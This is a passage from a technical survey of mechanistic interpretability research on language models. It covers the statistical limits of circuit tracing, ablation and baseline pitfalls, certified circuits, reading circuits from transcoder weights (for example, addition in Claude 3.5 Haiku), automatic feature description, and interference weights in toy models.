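Tracing more prompts helps with the claim that a model always uses a component, and we can calculate how much. Suppose a component is absent on a share $q$ of all prompts of some kind. The probability that it appears on all of $n$ randomly drawn prompts is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

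| Random prompts, all containing the component | Upper bound on how often it is absent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So a component found in a single trace could still be missing from 95% of prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a more general version of this calculation, for the number of prompts needed to bound a circuit's errors. In one case that number is also 59. With 95% probability, the largest error on 59 random prompts is at least as large as the true 95th percentile.

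The bound applies only to a component the researcher chose before looking at the traces. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, each active on 80% of prompts, independently of the others. The chance that a given feature is active on all 20 prompts in a sample is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, so about 12 features will appear in all 20 graphs. A researcher who searches the graphs for shared features will find these 12 and may report that each is absent on at most 14% of prompts, when the true figure is 20%.

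Hand-picked prompts don't justify even this bound, because the reason for picking a prompt may be connected with the route the model takes. Suppose a model uses route A on 60% of prompts and route B on the other 40%, and B works mostly by directing attention, which makes its graphs unreadable. A researcher who sets unreadable graphs aside will find route A in all of the 20 graphs they keep. The 14% bound is then correct for prompts with readable graphs, but the model doesn't use A on 40% of prompts overall.

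Published work often selects examples in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues write that they focused on cases where attention was not the crux of the computation. This is a sensible way to introduce a method, but it means their case studies are not a random sample of the model's behaviour. Random sampling from a template solves the problem only for that template. We can't learn how the model keeps track of names in a news report by testing it on a thousand sentences about who gave what to whom in a shop.

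### Errors that more prompts don't remove

Even with a perfect sample of prompts, every trace may share the same measurement error. The choice of corrupted prompt is one source of this error, because a component gets credit only for information that differs between the original and corrupted prompts.

The choice of baseline can greatly affect how faithful a circuit appears. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran the published Mary-and-John circuit for GPT-2 Small with everything outside it set to its values from another prompt. They compared the output with the full model's using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence averaged 0.59 when the other prompt had the same place and object, as in the circuit's original tests, and 5.15 when it could be any prompt of the same type. The researchers defend the harsher test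 because the published explanation of the circuit doesn't mention places or objects, so changing them shouldn't make the output less like the full model's. But someone who claimed only that the circuit moves names might object that the harsher test also disrupts parts of the model that were never in dispute. Neither baseline is neutral, so any claim about a circuit's faithfulness needs to state which one was used.

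Gradients introduce another error when a component's effect has levelled off. Suppose the output is the smaller of $x$ and 1, and a component sets $x$ to 3. A slight change in $x$ doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching scores the component zero. But ablating the component, which sets $x$ to 0, lowers the output from 1 to 0. The same can happen with an attention head that gives 99.9% of its attention to one token, since a small change in the raw score barely alters the share. Integrated gradients reduce this error because some of their steps fall where the effect has not levelled off.

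Ablation avoids the gradient problem, but it can mislead because some components do little until another component fails. Suppose component A contributes 3 to the answer's score and component B contributes nothing, but B contributes 2 whenever A is missing. Removing A lowers the score by only 1, so the experiment understates what A normally does. Removing B has no effect, and only removing both reveals the full loss of 3. A researcher who traces the model after ablating A will also find B and may wrongly add it to the normal mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues list this backup behaviour among the known difficulties of circuit discovery, crediting 2023 work by McGrath and others. Kamath and colleagues had encountered a version of it with "Aunt Sally", where later heads compensated for the heads the researchers had changed. Holding the later components at their normal values during the ablation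 recovers A's contribution of 3, but the result no longer predicts what the model would do without A.

Feature labels can also be wrong, since researchers usually choose them after reading only a selection of the texts on which a feature is active. Addition is one of the few tasks where they can check a label exactly, by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found numerous mistakes in their own labels. For example, they had labelled one feature as active for any sum ending in 5, when it was active only for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both descriptions fit the texts they had read, in which a 5 came next. They also thought some features responded to only a few inputs, when those inputs were just the ones common in the data. They expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusal, where nobody can list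 every case.

A feature can also work differently in a new setting even if its label is right. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, an informal experiment posted on a web forum, added Michael Jordan features to a prompt about the fictional "Michael Batkin". At twice their normal strength, the features made "basketball" the most likely next word, raising its probability from 3.4% to 12.5%. In Arabic, they worked at normal strength but failed at double strength. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a few names in one small model, but testing only in English would not have revealed the difference.

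### Causes that leave no node in the graph

Leaving inactive features out of an attribution graph keeps it small, but a model may give an answer because some feature is *not* active.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known entities and for questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose that on a question about Michael Jordan, a "can't answer" feature receives 5 from the question and −8 from the Jordan features. The total is −3, so the feature's activation is zero, and neither the feature nor the −8 appears in the graph. The graph can show why the model said "basketball" rather than "football", but not why it answered at all. With the made-up name "Michael Batkin", the −8 is missing, so the feature has an activation of 5 and the model declines to answer.

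This gap matters most for hallucinations. Suppose the name of a minor public figure contributes −6, which is enough to switch off the "can't answer" feature even though the model has no information about the person's career. The model then outputs a guess. A graph of active features leaves out the −6, which is the cause we would most like to find.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph by hand, but they must first suspect that it matters, and there are tens of millions of candidates. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by pairing prompts about known entities with prompts about unknown ones and keeping the features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. The "can't answer" features are active on the Batkin prompt, so they are kept, and the researchers can then compute what pushes them below zero on the Jordan prompt. This method can reveal only differences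 that the researcher thought to include, so it misses any feature that is suppressed on both prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest searching for inactive features that would become active after a single ablation.

In principle, the weights show suppression without any prompts, since a negative connection exists whether or not its target is active. But many connections in the weights do nothing useful, and one way to remove them is to keep only pairs of features that are often active together. A feature that reliably switches another off is seldom active at the same time, so this filter discards the connection between them.

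Independent evidence suggests that recognising an entity affects whether a model answers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that distinguish entities a model knows, such as Michael Jordan, from ones it doesn't, such as the misspelled "Michael Joordan". Steering the model along these directions could make it refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about entities it would normally decline to discuss. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the directions also worked in the chat model, which had learned to refuse in later training. These experiments didn't test whether recognition affects refusal by suppressing a "can't answer" feature.

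A large effect from intervening on features like these can also be misread. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, ablating the 200 top-ranked features changed refusals by four to eight standard deviations more than ablating 200 random features did. When Claude graded the answers, wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and right answers had fallen from 8% to zero, so the ablation had made the model confabulate more. The change in refusals did not establish that these features help the model judge when it knows an answer, because a random control tests only whether the choice of features matters.

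### Looking for the prompts where a circuit fails

Researchers can support a wider claim by finding a circuit on one set of prompts and testing it on another. The result is usually an average, which may look good even if the circuit fails on a recognisable minority of prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore looked at the worst cases. They tested the Mary-and-John circuit, a circuit for completing a date with a later year, and a small attention-only model's circuit for predicting the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts and measured the KL divergence on all million pairs.

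| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The circuit did worst on an ordinary Mary-and-John prompt: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". Several other bad cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers speculate that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their sentences used only eight objects, so the circuit may also fail on other kinds of object.

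Seven of the ten worst Python cases had the same replacement prompt, whose function has a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word didn't appear in the original prompt. The later-year circuit did much better, and its top answer matched the full model's in all ten of its worst cases. Its largest divergences came from years such as 1694, after which few valid answers remain in the century.

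Harsh replacement prompts explain only part of the failures. When the researchers matched the prompts as the original studies did, the averages fell sharply, but the worst Mary-and-John case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

This test can give a statistical guarantee about nearly all prompts from the distribution the researchers sampled. The million pairs reuse the same prompts, so they are not a million independent samples. If we count them as 1,000, the test gives an upper bound on the 99th percentile of the error with about 93% confidence. It doesn't bound the largest error, because the researchers may not have drawn the worst prompt, and it doesn't cover other templates.

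### Stability as a predictor of generalisation

Another approach is to ask whether a model that uses the same circuit for every version of a task also performs better. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divides a task into subtasks and scores every edge on each by its average ablation effect. Keeping the scores avoids an arbitrary cutoff for which edges belong to the circuit. The stability of the model is then

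$$\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\big],$$

where $c_s$ is the list of edge scores for subtask $s$, and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation. If there are several ways to divide the task, Sun uses the one with the lowest stability.

Sun tested Gemma 2 2B on addition, with 64 subtasks defined by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. If we link subtasks whose circuits correlate at 0.6 or more, they form roughly five groups. These include sums of two equally long numbers, sums where the first number is longer, and sums where the second is longer. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks fall into one group, so their circuits probably share some components.

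Accuracy also varied between the groups. The model got 70% of sums right when it added a two-digit number to a six-digit one, but only 47% when the order was reversed. It got 22% right with two eight-digit numbers and 6% when the second number had only seven digits, although the second task looks easier. A trace of 36 + 59 comes from the group with equally long numbers, so on this evidence it would be a poor guide to how the model adds numbers of very different lengths.

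A model should sometimes use different circuits for different forms of a prompt. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions with and without parentheses. When the only operator is "not", adding parentheses never changes an expression's value, but the model used significantly different circuits for the two forms, and its performance dropped by 40%. When an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change its value, so a competent model should treat the two forms differently. The circuits differed again for these expressions, but accuracy was much steadier.

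In a third study, asking Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step about sports statements raised both accuracy and circuit stability. But the subtasks were random fifths of one dataset, so Sun acknowledges that it mainly measured how noisy the circuits were.

Stability does not guarantee anything about new prompts, and the evidence that it predicts generalisation is a correlation in a few tasks and models. Poor generalisation may instead cause instability. When a model mostly guesses, ablating an edge may have only small and erratic effects, and erratic scores correlate poorly. Two subtasks may also use different edges for the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found with copying. Sun accepts this but argues that a model with duplicate mechanisms should generalise less well than one without them.

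### What a certificate covers

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, provide a formal guarantee for the narrower question of whether small changes to the dataset would change the circuit. They delete examples at random, run a circuit-discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They certify a component as part of the circuit if the method selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and as outside the circuit if the method rejects it equally consistently. They make no decision about the remaining components and leave them out of the circuit.

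An edited example can affect a run only if it survives the random deletion. If each example has a probability $p$ of deletion, all $r$ edited examples disappear with probability $p^r$, so $r$ edits can shift a component's share of the vote by at most $1-p^r$. A component with a share above $\tau$ therefore keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1-p^r) \ge 0.5$, which gives the largest number of edits the certificate covers:

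$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With the settings that Anani and colleagues use for image models, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this comes to one edit. They report certificates for up to 59 edits, but reaching 59 at the same $\tau$ requires deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, so the dataset has to be large.

The guarantee holds for each certified component, with 99.9% confidence, when up to $r$ examples are added, removed or replaced. It doesn't establish that the component belongs in a correct explanation. If a discovery method makes the same error on every subsample, the certified result will contain that error. Likewise, a dataset that mixes addition with entity binding could yield a certified circuit that contains both mechanisms.

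In practice, removing unstable components made circuits smaller. On Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 Small, the uncertified circuit needed 30% of the model's edges to reach 100% accuracy, while the certified one needed 13%. On a harder version of the task with shifted prompts, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. These results suggest that stable components often transfer better, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that they will.

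The most dramatic figures come from image models and should be read with some caution. On a set of difficult photographs, certified circuits for ResNet-101 averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 60% for uncertified circuits and 7% for the full model. A circuit that much more accurate than the model can't faithfully describe how the model handles those photographs. Anani and colleagues also test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%.

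They contrast their certificate with one by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), which keeps the circuit fixed and guarantees that it remains faithful under small changes to the input. That certificate covers new inputs only if they are very close to those already tested, and it is limited to small models and datasets because it relies on exact verification.

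## Reading circuits from weights alone

A circuit built from sampled prompts describes only those prompts and others like them, however many are sampled. The weights between features are fixed and apply to every prompt, including untested ones, so in principle a researcher could draw a circuit from them without running the model. Researchers who read circuits from weights have also used activations, whether to choose the features, label them or check the result.

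### The virtual weight between two features

With a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight has to count every vector that the source writes before the target reads the stream. Let $d_s^{\ell}$ be the vector that a source feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and let $e_t$ be the encoder vector of a target feature $t$. Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight between them as

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t,$$

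where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the two features read the stream. Suppose the source reads at layer 3 and the target at layer 6, and the source's vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 have dot products of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2 with $e_t$. The virtual weight is 0.7. For a target with the same encoder vector at layer 5, it would be 0.9, because the last of the three vectors would arrive too late to count.

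The formula leaves out paths through attention heads and through other features. A path through another feature can reverse the source's overall effect on the target. Suppose a source with an activation of 3 has a virtual weight of 2 to a target, so it adds 6 directly. If it also raises a third feature's activation by 4, and that feature has a weight of −2 to the target, the indirect path subtracts 8 and the source lowers the target's input by 2 overall. A weight graph contains all the edges in this example, but not the third feature's activation, which depends on the prompt.

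A virtual weight therefore shows that in any context where the source is active, it directly pushes the target up or down in proportion to its activation. The weight doesn't show how often the source is active, or whether the push ever changes what the model does. Many large weights connect features that are never active together. The weight also describes the transcoder, which may not use the same mechanism as the model.

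### The circuit for 36 + 59

Addition is a good test because researchers can work out exactly what each feature responds to. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and looked at the features active on the equals sign. They plotted each feature's activity on a grid with a cell for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that depends only on the sum appears as a diagonal line, and one that depends on the operands' last digits appears as a lattice of points.

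The graph for this prompt starts with features for the two operands. Some represent the exact number, some its last digit, and some its approximate size. Three paths lead from these features to the answer. On one path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. The researchers call the 6-and-9 feature a lookup-table feature because it links a particular pair of inputs to its result. The other two paths estimate the size of the sum, one roughly and one more precisely, and lead to a feature for sums near 92. The last digit and the estimate together activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

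Interventions mostly agreed with the graph, which correctly predicted which path would fail but not always the exact wrong answer. Suppressing the last-digit feature for either operand suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size estimates mostly intact. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6 of 36, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit of 95 and taken the last digit from 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 of 59 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

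### The same circuit for every sum

The trace of 36 + 59 covers only one of the ten ordered pairs of last digits whose sum ends in 5. To see the rest, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts of this form, kept every feature active on at least 10 of them, and computed the virtual weights between those features. In the 18-layer research model, this left 2,931 features, which form at most about 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion for a dictionary of 10 million features.

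Most edges in the resulting graph made sense given what the two features they connect respond to. Features that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from the feature for 6 + 9 and one for 7 + 8. A trace of 36 + 59 could not have revealed the input from the 7 + 8 feature. Lookup-table features for last digits also promote the matching outputs directly, and low-precision features promote outputs in the right range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

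Nikankin and colleagues earlier described language models' method of addition as a "bag of heuristics", a set of partial rules that together favour the right answer. The weight graph shows how these rules feed into one another. The prompt and weight graphs show the same general structure, in which operand features feed lookup-table features, which feed sum features. This comparison is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how accurately the weights would predict the strength of each edge on a new addition problem.

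The lookup-table features are there because no feature can detect an exact sum directly from the operands. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. If attention heads deliver each operand in the same way whatever the other operand is, the total for $x + y$ has the form

$$T(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + b,$$

where $p(x)$ and $q(y)$ are the contributions of the two operands and $b$ is a constant. It follows that

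$$T(1,4) + T(2,3) = T(1,3) + T(2,4),$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A general "sum = 5" feature must be active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. Suppose the threshold is zero and both of these totals are 2. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must then also add up to 4, so at least one is positive, and the feature wrongly responds to a sum of 4 or 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It applies to the model's own neurons as well, since they also apply a nonlinear function to a sum of inputs.

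The feature for 6 + 9 satisfies the constraint. It can be active on both 36 + 59 and 16 + 29, because swapping the second operands gives 36 + 29 and 16 + 59, which have the same last digits. A later feature can then collect the outputs of several lookup-table features and respond to any sum ending in 5, because each lookup-table feature has already applied its own threshold. A feature that responds to any sum above 50 doesn't need this extra step, because it can add the two operands and use 50 as its threshold.

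The edges in this graph come from the weights, but the choice of nodes depends on activations. The cutoff of 10 prompts would exclude a feature active only when the sum is exactly 5, since it would be active on just six of the 10,000 prompts, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0. The labels also depend on activations, since they come from the grids. The weights also don't show how the digits reach the equals sign, because attention heads carry them there.

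There may be other good ways to divide the same computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the model's representations of numbers and found directions for a number's size and for its remainder when divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Their results suggest that the model works with several remainders separately and combines them at the end. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as roughly a high-precision and low-precision version of that method. They say these features may not divide the computation in the simplest way, and some of their less important features may be artefacts of periodic patterns in how the model represents numbers.

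Outside arithmetic, they mostly found global connections hard to understand. They describe the goal of circuit research as a graph whose units and edges are interpretable and valid everywhere. The addition graph comes close to this for one narrow kind of prompt.

### Guessing a feature's role without reading the text

For most features, researchers can't list every relevant input as they can for addition. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore tested whether they could use circuits to work out what an unknown feature responds to. They picked features at random from the transcoder for the ninth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers and studied each one without seeing any text on which it was active. They could inspect the weights freely and use activations from a prompt, but had to refer to the prompt and its tokens by number. Hiding the text guards against confirmation bias, because a researcher who already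 knows that a feature responds to citations may notice only the parts of the circuit that fit.

Their main example is feature 355, and the evidence came partly from hidden prompts and partly from weights:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Find a token on which the feature is strongly active | Activations on 12,800 hidden prompts |
| Find the earlier features and heads that contributed there | Activations and attention on one hidden prompt |
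| Label the first-layer features among them | Weights, through de-embeddings |
| Label the later features among them | Weights, through their strongest connections from first-layer features |
| Check the guess | The text of the prompts |

The researchers began with token 37 of a hidden prompt, where feature 355 had an activation of 11.91. Two first-layer features on that token contributed strongly, and their de-embeddings were variants of a semicolon. A seventh-layer feature on the same token had its strongest fixed connections from those two features. The preceding token contributed through a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967. The surname feature described above was active one token earlier, and an opening bracket appeared four tokens before that. A second hidden prompt added a feature whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". The researchers guessed that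 feature 355 responds to semicolons in academic citations. When they read the text, the feature's strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", which was the prompt they had started with.

Many of the citations had a comma before the year, but the circuit contained no comma feature. The researchers tested whether the comma mattered by comparing "(Leisman, 1976;" with "(Leisman 1976;". The feature's activation was 12.5 with the comma and 12.1 without it, so the circuit was correct to omit it. When they replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, both activations fell by more than half, to about 4.9, but remained almost equal, so the transcoders had preserved which parts of the text mattered.

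One problem with this test is that knowing which first-layer features are active can reveal much of the hidden prompt, because these features usually respond to single tokens. In a restricted version, the researchers could look up the fixed connections from first-layer features to later ones, but they could not use any information from the prompts about first-layer features, including whether they were active. For one feature, the strongest contributor on the current token had fixed connections from features for "interview", "interviewed" and "Transcript". Fixed paths through attention heads led back to features for "In" and words such as "allegedly". The researchers correctly guessed that the feature responds to phrases about someone saying something in an interview.

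The paper gives a total of nine case studies in one place and eight in another, with six of the eight restricted. Its results table lists nine, seven of them restricted. The researchers graded five of the nine as successes, two as mostly successes and two as failures. One success was a correct prediction that a feature would be largely uninterpretable.

Both failures came in restricted studies, and in both the guess was too narrow. The researchers guessed that one feature responds to biology as a subject of study, but it also responds to chemistry, psychology and economics. They guessed that another responds to phrases like "with a total estimated", which matched many of its strongest examples, but many weaker ones were quite different. They had studied three hidden prompts, all chosen because the feature was especially active on them, and the weights could not make up for this narrow sample.

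One guess was partly right but erred in the opposite direction by being too broad. Feature 235 depended mainly on an eighth-layer feature with strong fixed connections from first-layer features for "caught", "captured" and "catch". The researchers guessed that it responds to past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but the examples that activated it most strongly contained only forms of "caught". The connection from "captured" may be too weak to activate the feature on its own, or something else may counteract it, and we can't tell which from the weight.

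In those examples, "caught" was also always a participle, as in "He was caught". The feature's activation was 20.0 on that sentence and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced the earlier MLP layers, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders had lost most of the distinction, so even a perfect reading of their weights would have missed much of it.

### Comparing weights and activations on 100 prompts

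On the later-year task, Dunefsky and colleagues could directly compare evidence from the weights with evidence from activations. The strongest fixed paths through the layer-9 head led back to first-layer features with two-digit numbers among their top de-embedding tokens. The first-layer features that contributed most on the prompts themselves also had two-digit numbers among their top tokens. Both methods therefore pointed to the same kind of token, though this is a looser test than checking whether they rank individual features in the same order.

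The weights also indicate which years should activate each layer-10 feature. For a feature $j$, the researchers took the set $S_j$ of ten first-layer features with the strongest fixed paths to it and calculated

$$D_j(y) = \sum_{i \in S_j} w_{ij}\,(E_y \cdot e_i),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the fixed path from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $E_y$ is the embedding of the two-digit number $y$. They compared these scores with each feature's direct effect on the logit of every possible year. For the three features that varied most, the score was highest for years where the feature promoted later years and suppressed earlier ones. This suggests a simple mechanism in which a feature detects a starting year in some range and promotes the years that follow.

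To see how many features the mechanism needs, the researchers kept only the $k$ most variable layer-10 features and set the rest to zero, then did the same with the layer's neurons. They measured performance as the total probability of years after the starting year minus the total probability of the other years. When they kept fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features did better than the neurons.

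Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because this feature promotes all years about equally. The researchers had ranked features by how much their activations varied, which doesn't guarantee that a feature helps with the task. Even the whole transcoder did not fully match the original model.

### Describing thousands of features automatically

Blind case studies take too much work to repeat for every feature in a model. *Circuit Insights*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduces an automatic method called WeightLens. WeightLens first uses a feature's de-embedding to list tokens that could activate the feature directly. It then finds the features in earlier layers with the strongest fixed connections to that feature and adds the tokens in their descriptions to the list. It works from the first layer to the last, so it can build each description from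 earlier ones.

At both steps, the method keeps only outliers. A token must score at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the average, depending on the model, and an earlier feature's connection must be at least 3 above. The threshold of 3 is fairly loose, since about 22 of the roughly 16,000 features in each earlier layer would pass it by chance if weights followed a normal distribution. The method therefore runs each candidate token through the model by itself and keeps only those that activate the feature. This requires no dataset and no second language model to write the description, but it uses activations.

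A layer-20 feature in Gemma 2 2B shows why the method uses both tokens and earlier features. The feature responds to forms of the word "all", but its top de-embedding tokens are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Its strong fixed connection from a layer-18 feature is more useful, because that feature's top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL". The same connection contributes 8.03 in an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all".

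The token "all" contributes slightly more in that graph (8.91), even though it isn't among the top de-embedding tokens. Graph edges can also include paths through attention heads, which may explain the difference. The researchers see the shared connection as support for their assumption that the strongest weights tend to matter across contexts, but they don't claim the connection will appear every time the model reads "all".

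The check on single tokens also limits which features WeightLens can describe. WeightLens finds descriptions for 58.8% of the transcoder features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. A feature that depends on context may not activate on any single token. These features are especially common in the middle layers of Gemma. In layer 12, most features respond to very specific patterns, and few have descriptions that pass the check.

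The researchers compared the descriptions for Gemma with two sets based on activations. One came from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, and the other from a method called MaxAct*, which gives a language model examples on which the feature is highly active. Another language model helped to score the descriptions. Clarity measures whether it can use a description to write text that activates the feature. Responsiveness measures whether the feature is more active on matching text than on random text, and purity measures whether its activity is confined to matching text. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature affects the model's output as the description implies. Averaged over the ten layers tested, the scores were:

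| Measure | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

WeightLens did better on clarity and worse on purity. A short list of tokens makes it easy to write text that activates a feature, but often leaves out other things the feature responds to. For example, one layer-3 feature responds to "receptor" and to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. WeightLens found a strong connection from a feature for "plots" and "plotted", but discarded those words because neither activates the layer-3 feature on its own. The connection was probably meaningful, so the description was correct but incomplete.

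Every method scored very low on faithfulness. The researchers attribute this to redundancy in the model, which means changing one transcoder feature seldom has a large effect. The scores therefore give little evidence that the descriptions explain how the features affect the model's answers.

### Features that depend on context

For the remaining features, *Circuit Insights* offers a companion method, CircuitLens, that uses prompts. It samples 100 texts spanning the full range of a feature's activations. In each text, it finds the earlier tokens that contributed most through attention heads and hides the rest. It then groups texts with similar contributing features and heads. A language model describes each group and combines the descriptions into one. The method can also include the tokens that the feature helped the model produce.

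CircuitLens can reveal patterns that a feature's activations alone would hide. One layer-21 feature is active on "on" and certain verbs, which suggests little about its purpose, but CircuitLens found that it mainly helps the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A layer-12 feature is active on many apparently unrelated words, but the tokens that contribute to it through attention show that it responds to things the text has already mentioned or marks with words such as "the" and "this".

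Because CircuitLens starts from prompts, its descriptions depend on the texts it samples. With 24 million tokens, its average clarity was 0.43, the same as MaxAct* with 2.3 billion. Adding the tokens found by WeightLens raised clarity to 0.51, although purity remained below that of MaxAct*. With the larger dataset and the most strongly activating examples, CircuitLens reached a clarity of 0.62 without WeightLens.

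The number of groups also suggests how many routes can activate a feature. In Gemma, features averaged 1.05 groups in the first layer and 4.5 in layer 7. These numbers depend on the clustering settings. For a feature that responds mainly to colours, one setting separated texts about white clothes from those about green or black containers and treated one about a grey mouse as an outlier, while a looser setting grouped them all together. The researchers preferred the looser grouping for this feature because the texts shared many earlier features for colours and materials.

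## Interference: large weights that do nothing useful

WeightLens starts from a feature's strongest connections because large weights often matter. But a large weight can also connect two unrelated features, in which case researchers call it an interference weight. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, write that avoiding these weights was their main motive for studying attribution graphs. An inactive feature contributes nothing on a given prompt, so a weight between two features that never occur together does not appear in the graph. A global circuit contains every weight, so anyone reading it has to decide which ones matter. Olah and colleagues think this problem may be the fundamental obstacle to understanding a whole model from its weights.

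### Why unwanted weights are unavoidable

Under some conditions, toy networks learn to represent five features in two dimensions, with their directions spaced evenly, 72° apart. If the network only has to pass each feature on unchanged, every feature would ideally have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. But the weight between two features is the dot product of their directions, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features further apart. Each feature therefore has four weights that serve no purpose.

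The network can tolerate this if only one feature is active at a time. When feature 1 has an activation of 1, its two neighbours receive 0.31 and the other two receive −0.81. Adding −0.31 to each output and then setting negative values to zero removes all four errors. This also lowers the correct output to 0.69, but slightly longer vectors can make up for that.

Suppose features 1 and 3 both have an activation of 1. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 from each, and the constant reduces the total to 0.31. Features 1 and 3 each receive 1 from themselves and −0.81 from each other, so the constant pushes both below zero. The output contains only feature 2, which was not in the input.

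More dimensions reduce the problem but do not remove it. Let $U$ be the matrix of dot products between $n$ features of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, where $n$ is larger than $m$. $U$ has at most $m$ non-zero eigenvalues, and they add up to $n$. The sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all the squared entries of $U$, is smallest when they are all equal. This gives

$$\sum_{i \neq j} U_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n^2}{m} - n.$$

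With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the right-hand side is 400 and there are 9,900 unwanted weights, so their root-mean-square size is at least 0.2 however the network arranges the features.

Interference would remain even if a feature dictionary captured every feature correctly, because the model would still have to send all its signals through a residual stream with fewer dimensions than features. Olah and colleagues call the resulting overlap between connections weight superposition.

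### What counts as an interference weight

To study these weights where the right answer is known, Olah and colleagues reused the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. It has 100 input features, each active 2% of the time, and squeezes them into 20 dimensions before trying to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \text{ReLU}(Ux + b), \qquad U = W^{\top}W.$$

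The earlier work used this network to study how features share space. The network can also serve as a very simple circuit that connects each feature to itself. $U$ then holds the circuit's 10,000 virtual weights, and only the 100 on the diagonal make the intended connections.

One way to define interference is as a deviation from the ideal weights, $U_{ij} - U^{\text{ideal}}_{ij}$. Another is by each weight's effect on the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

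$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{network with } U_{ij} \text{ set to } 0) - L(\text{network}).$$

The loss definition counts a weight as real if removing it raises the loss, and as interference otherwise. This can disagree with the deviation definition. If a feature's weight to itself is 0.8 instead of 1, the deviation definition splits it into an ideal weight of 1 and interference of −0.2. The loss definition counts the whole weight as real, because removing it would raise the loss.

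Nobody knows the ideal weights of a language model. In principle, one could write out all its virtual weights as separate numbers and train them further, and the interference should mostly disappear. This is impractical for a large model, and Olah and colleagues point out that the training might also create new features that share space, or add useful connections that the original model never had. The loss definition avoids these problems but requires a separate ablation for every pair of features, far too many for a large model.

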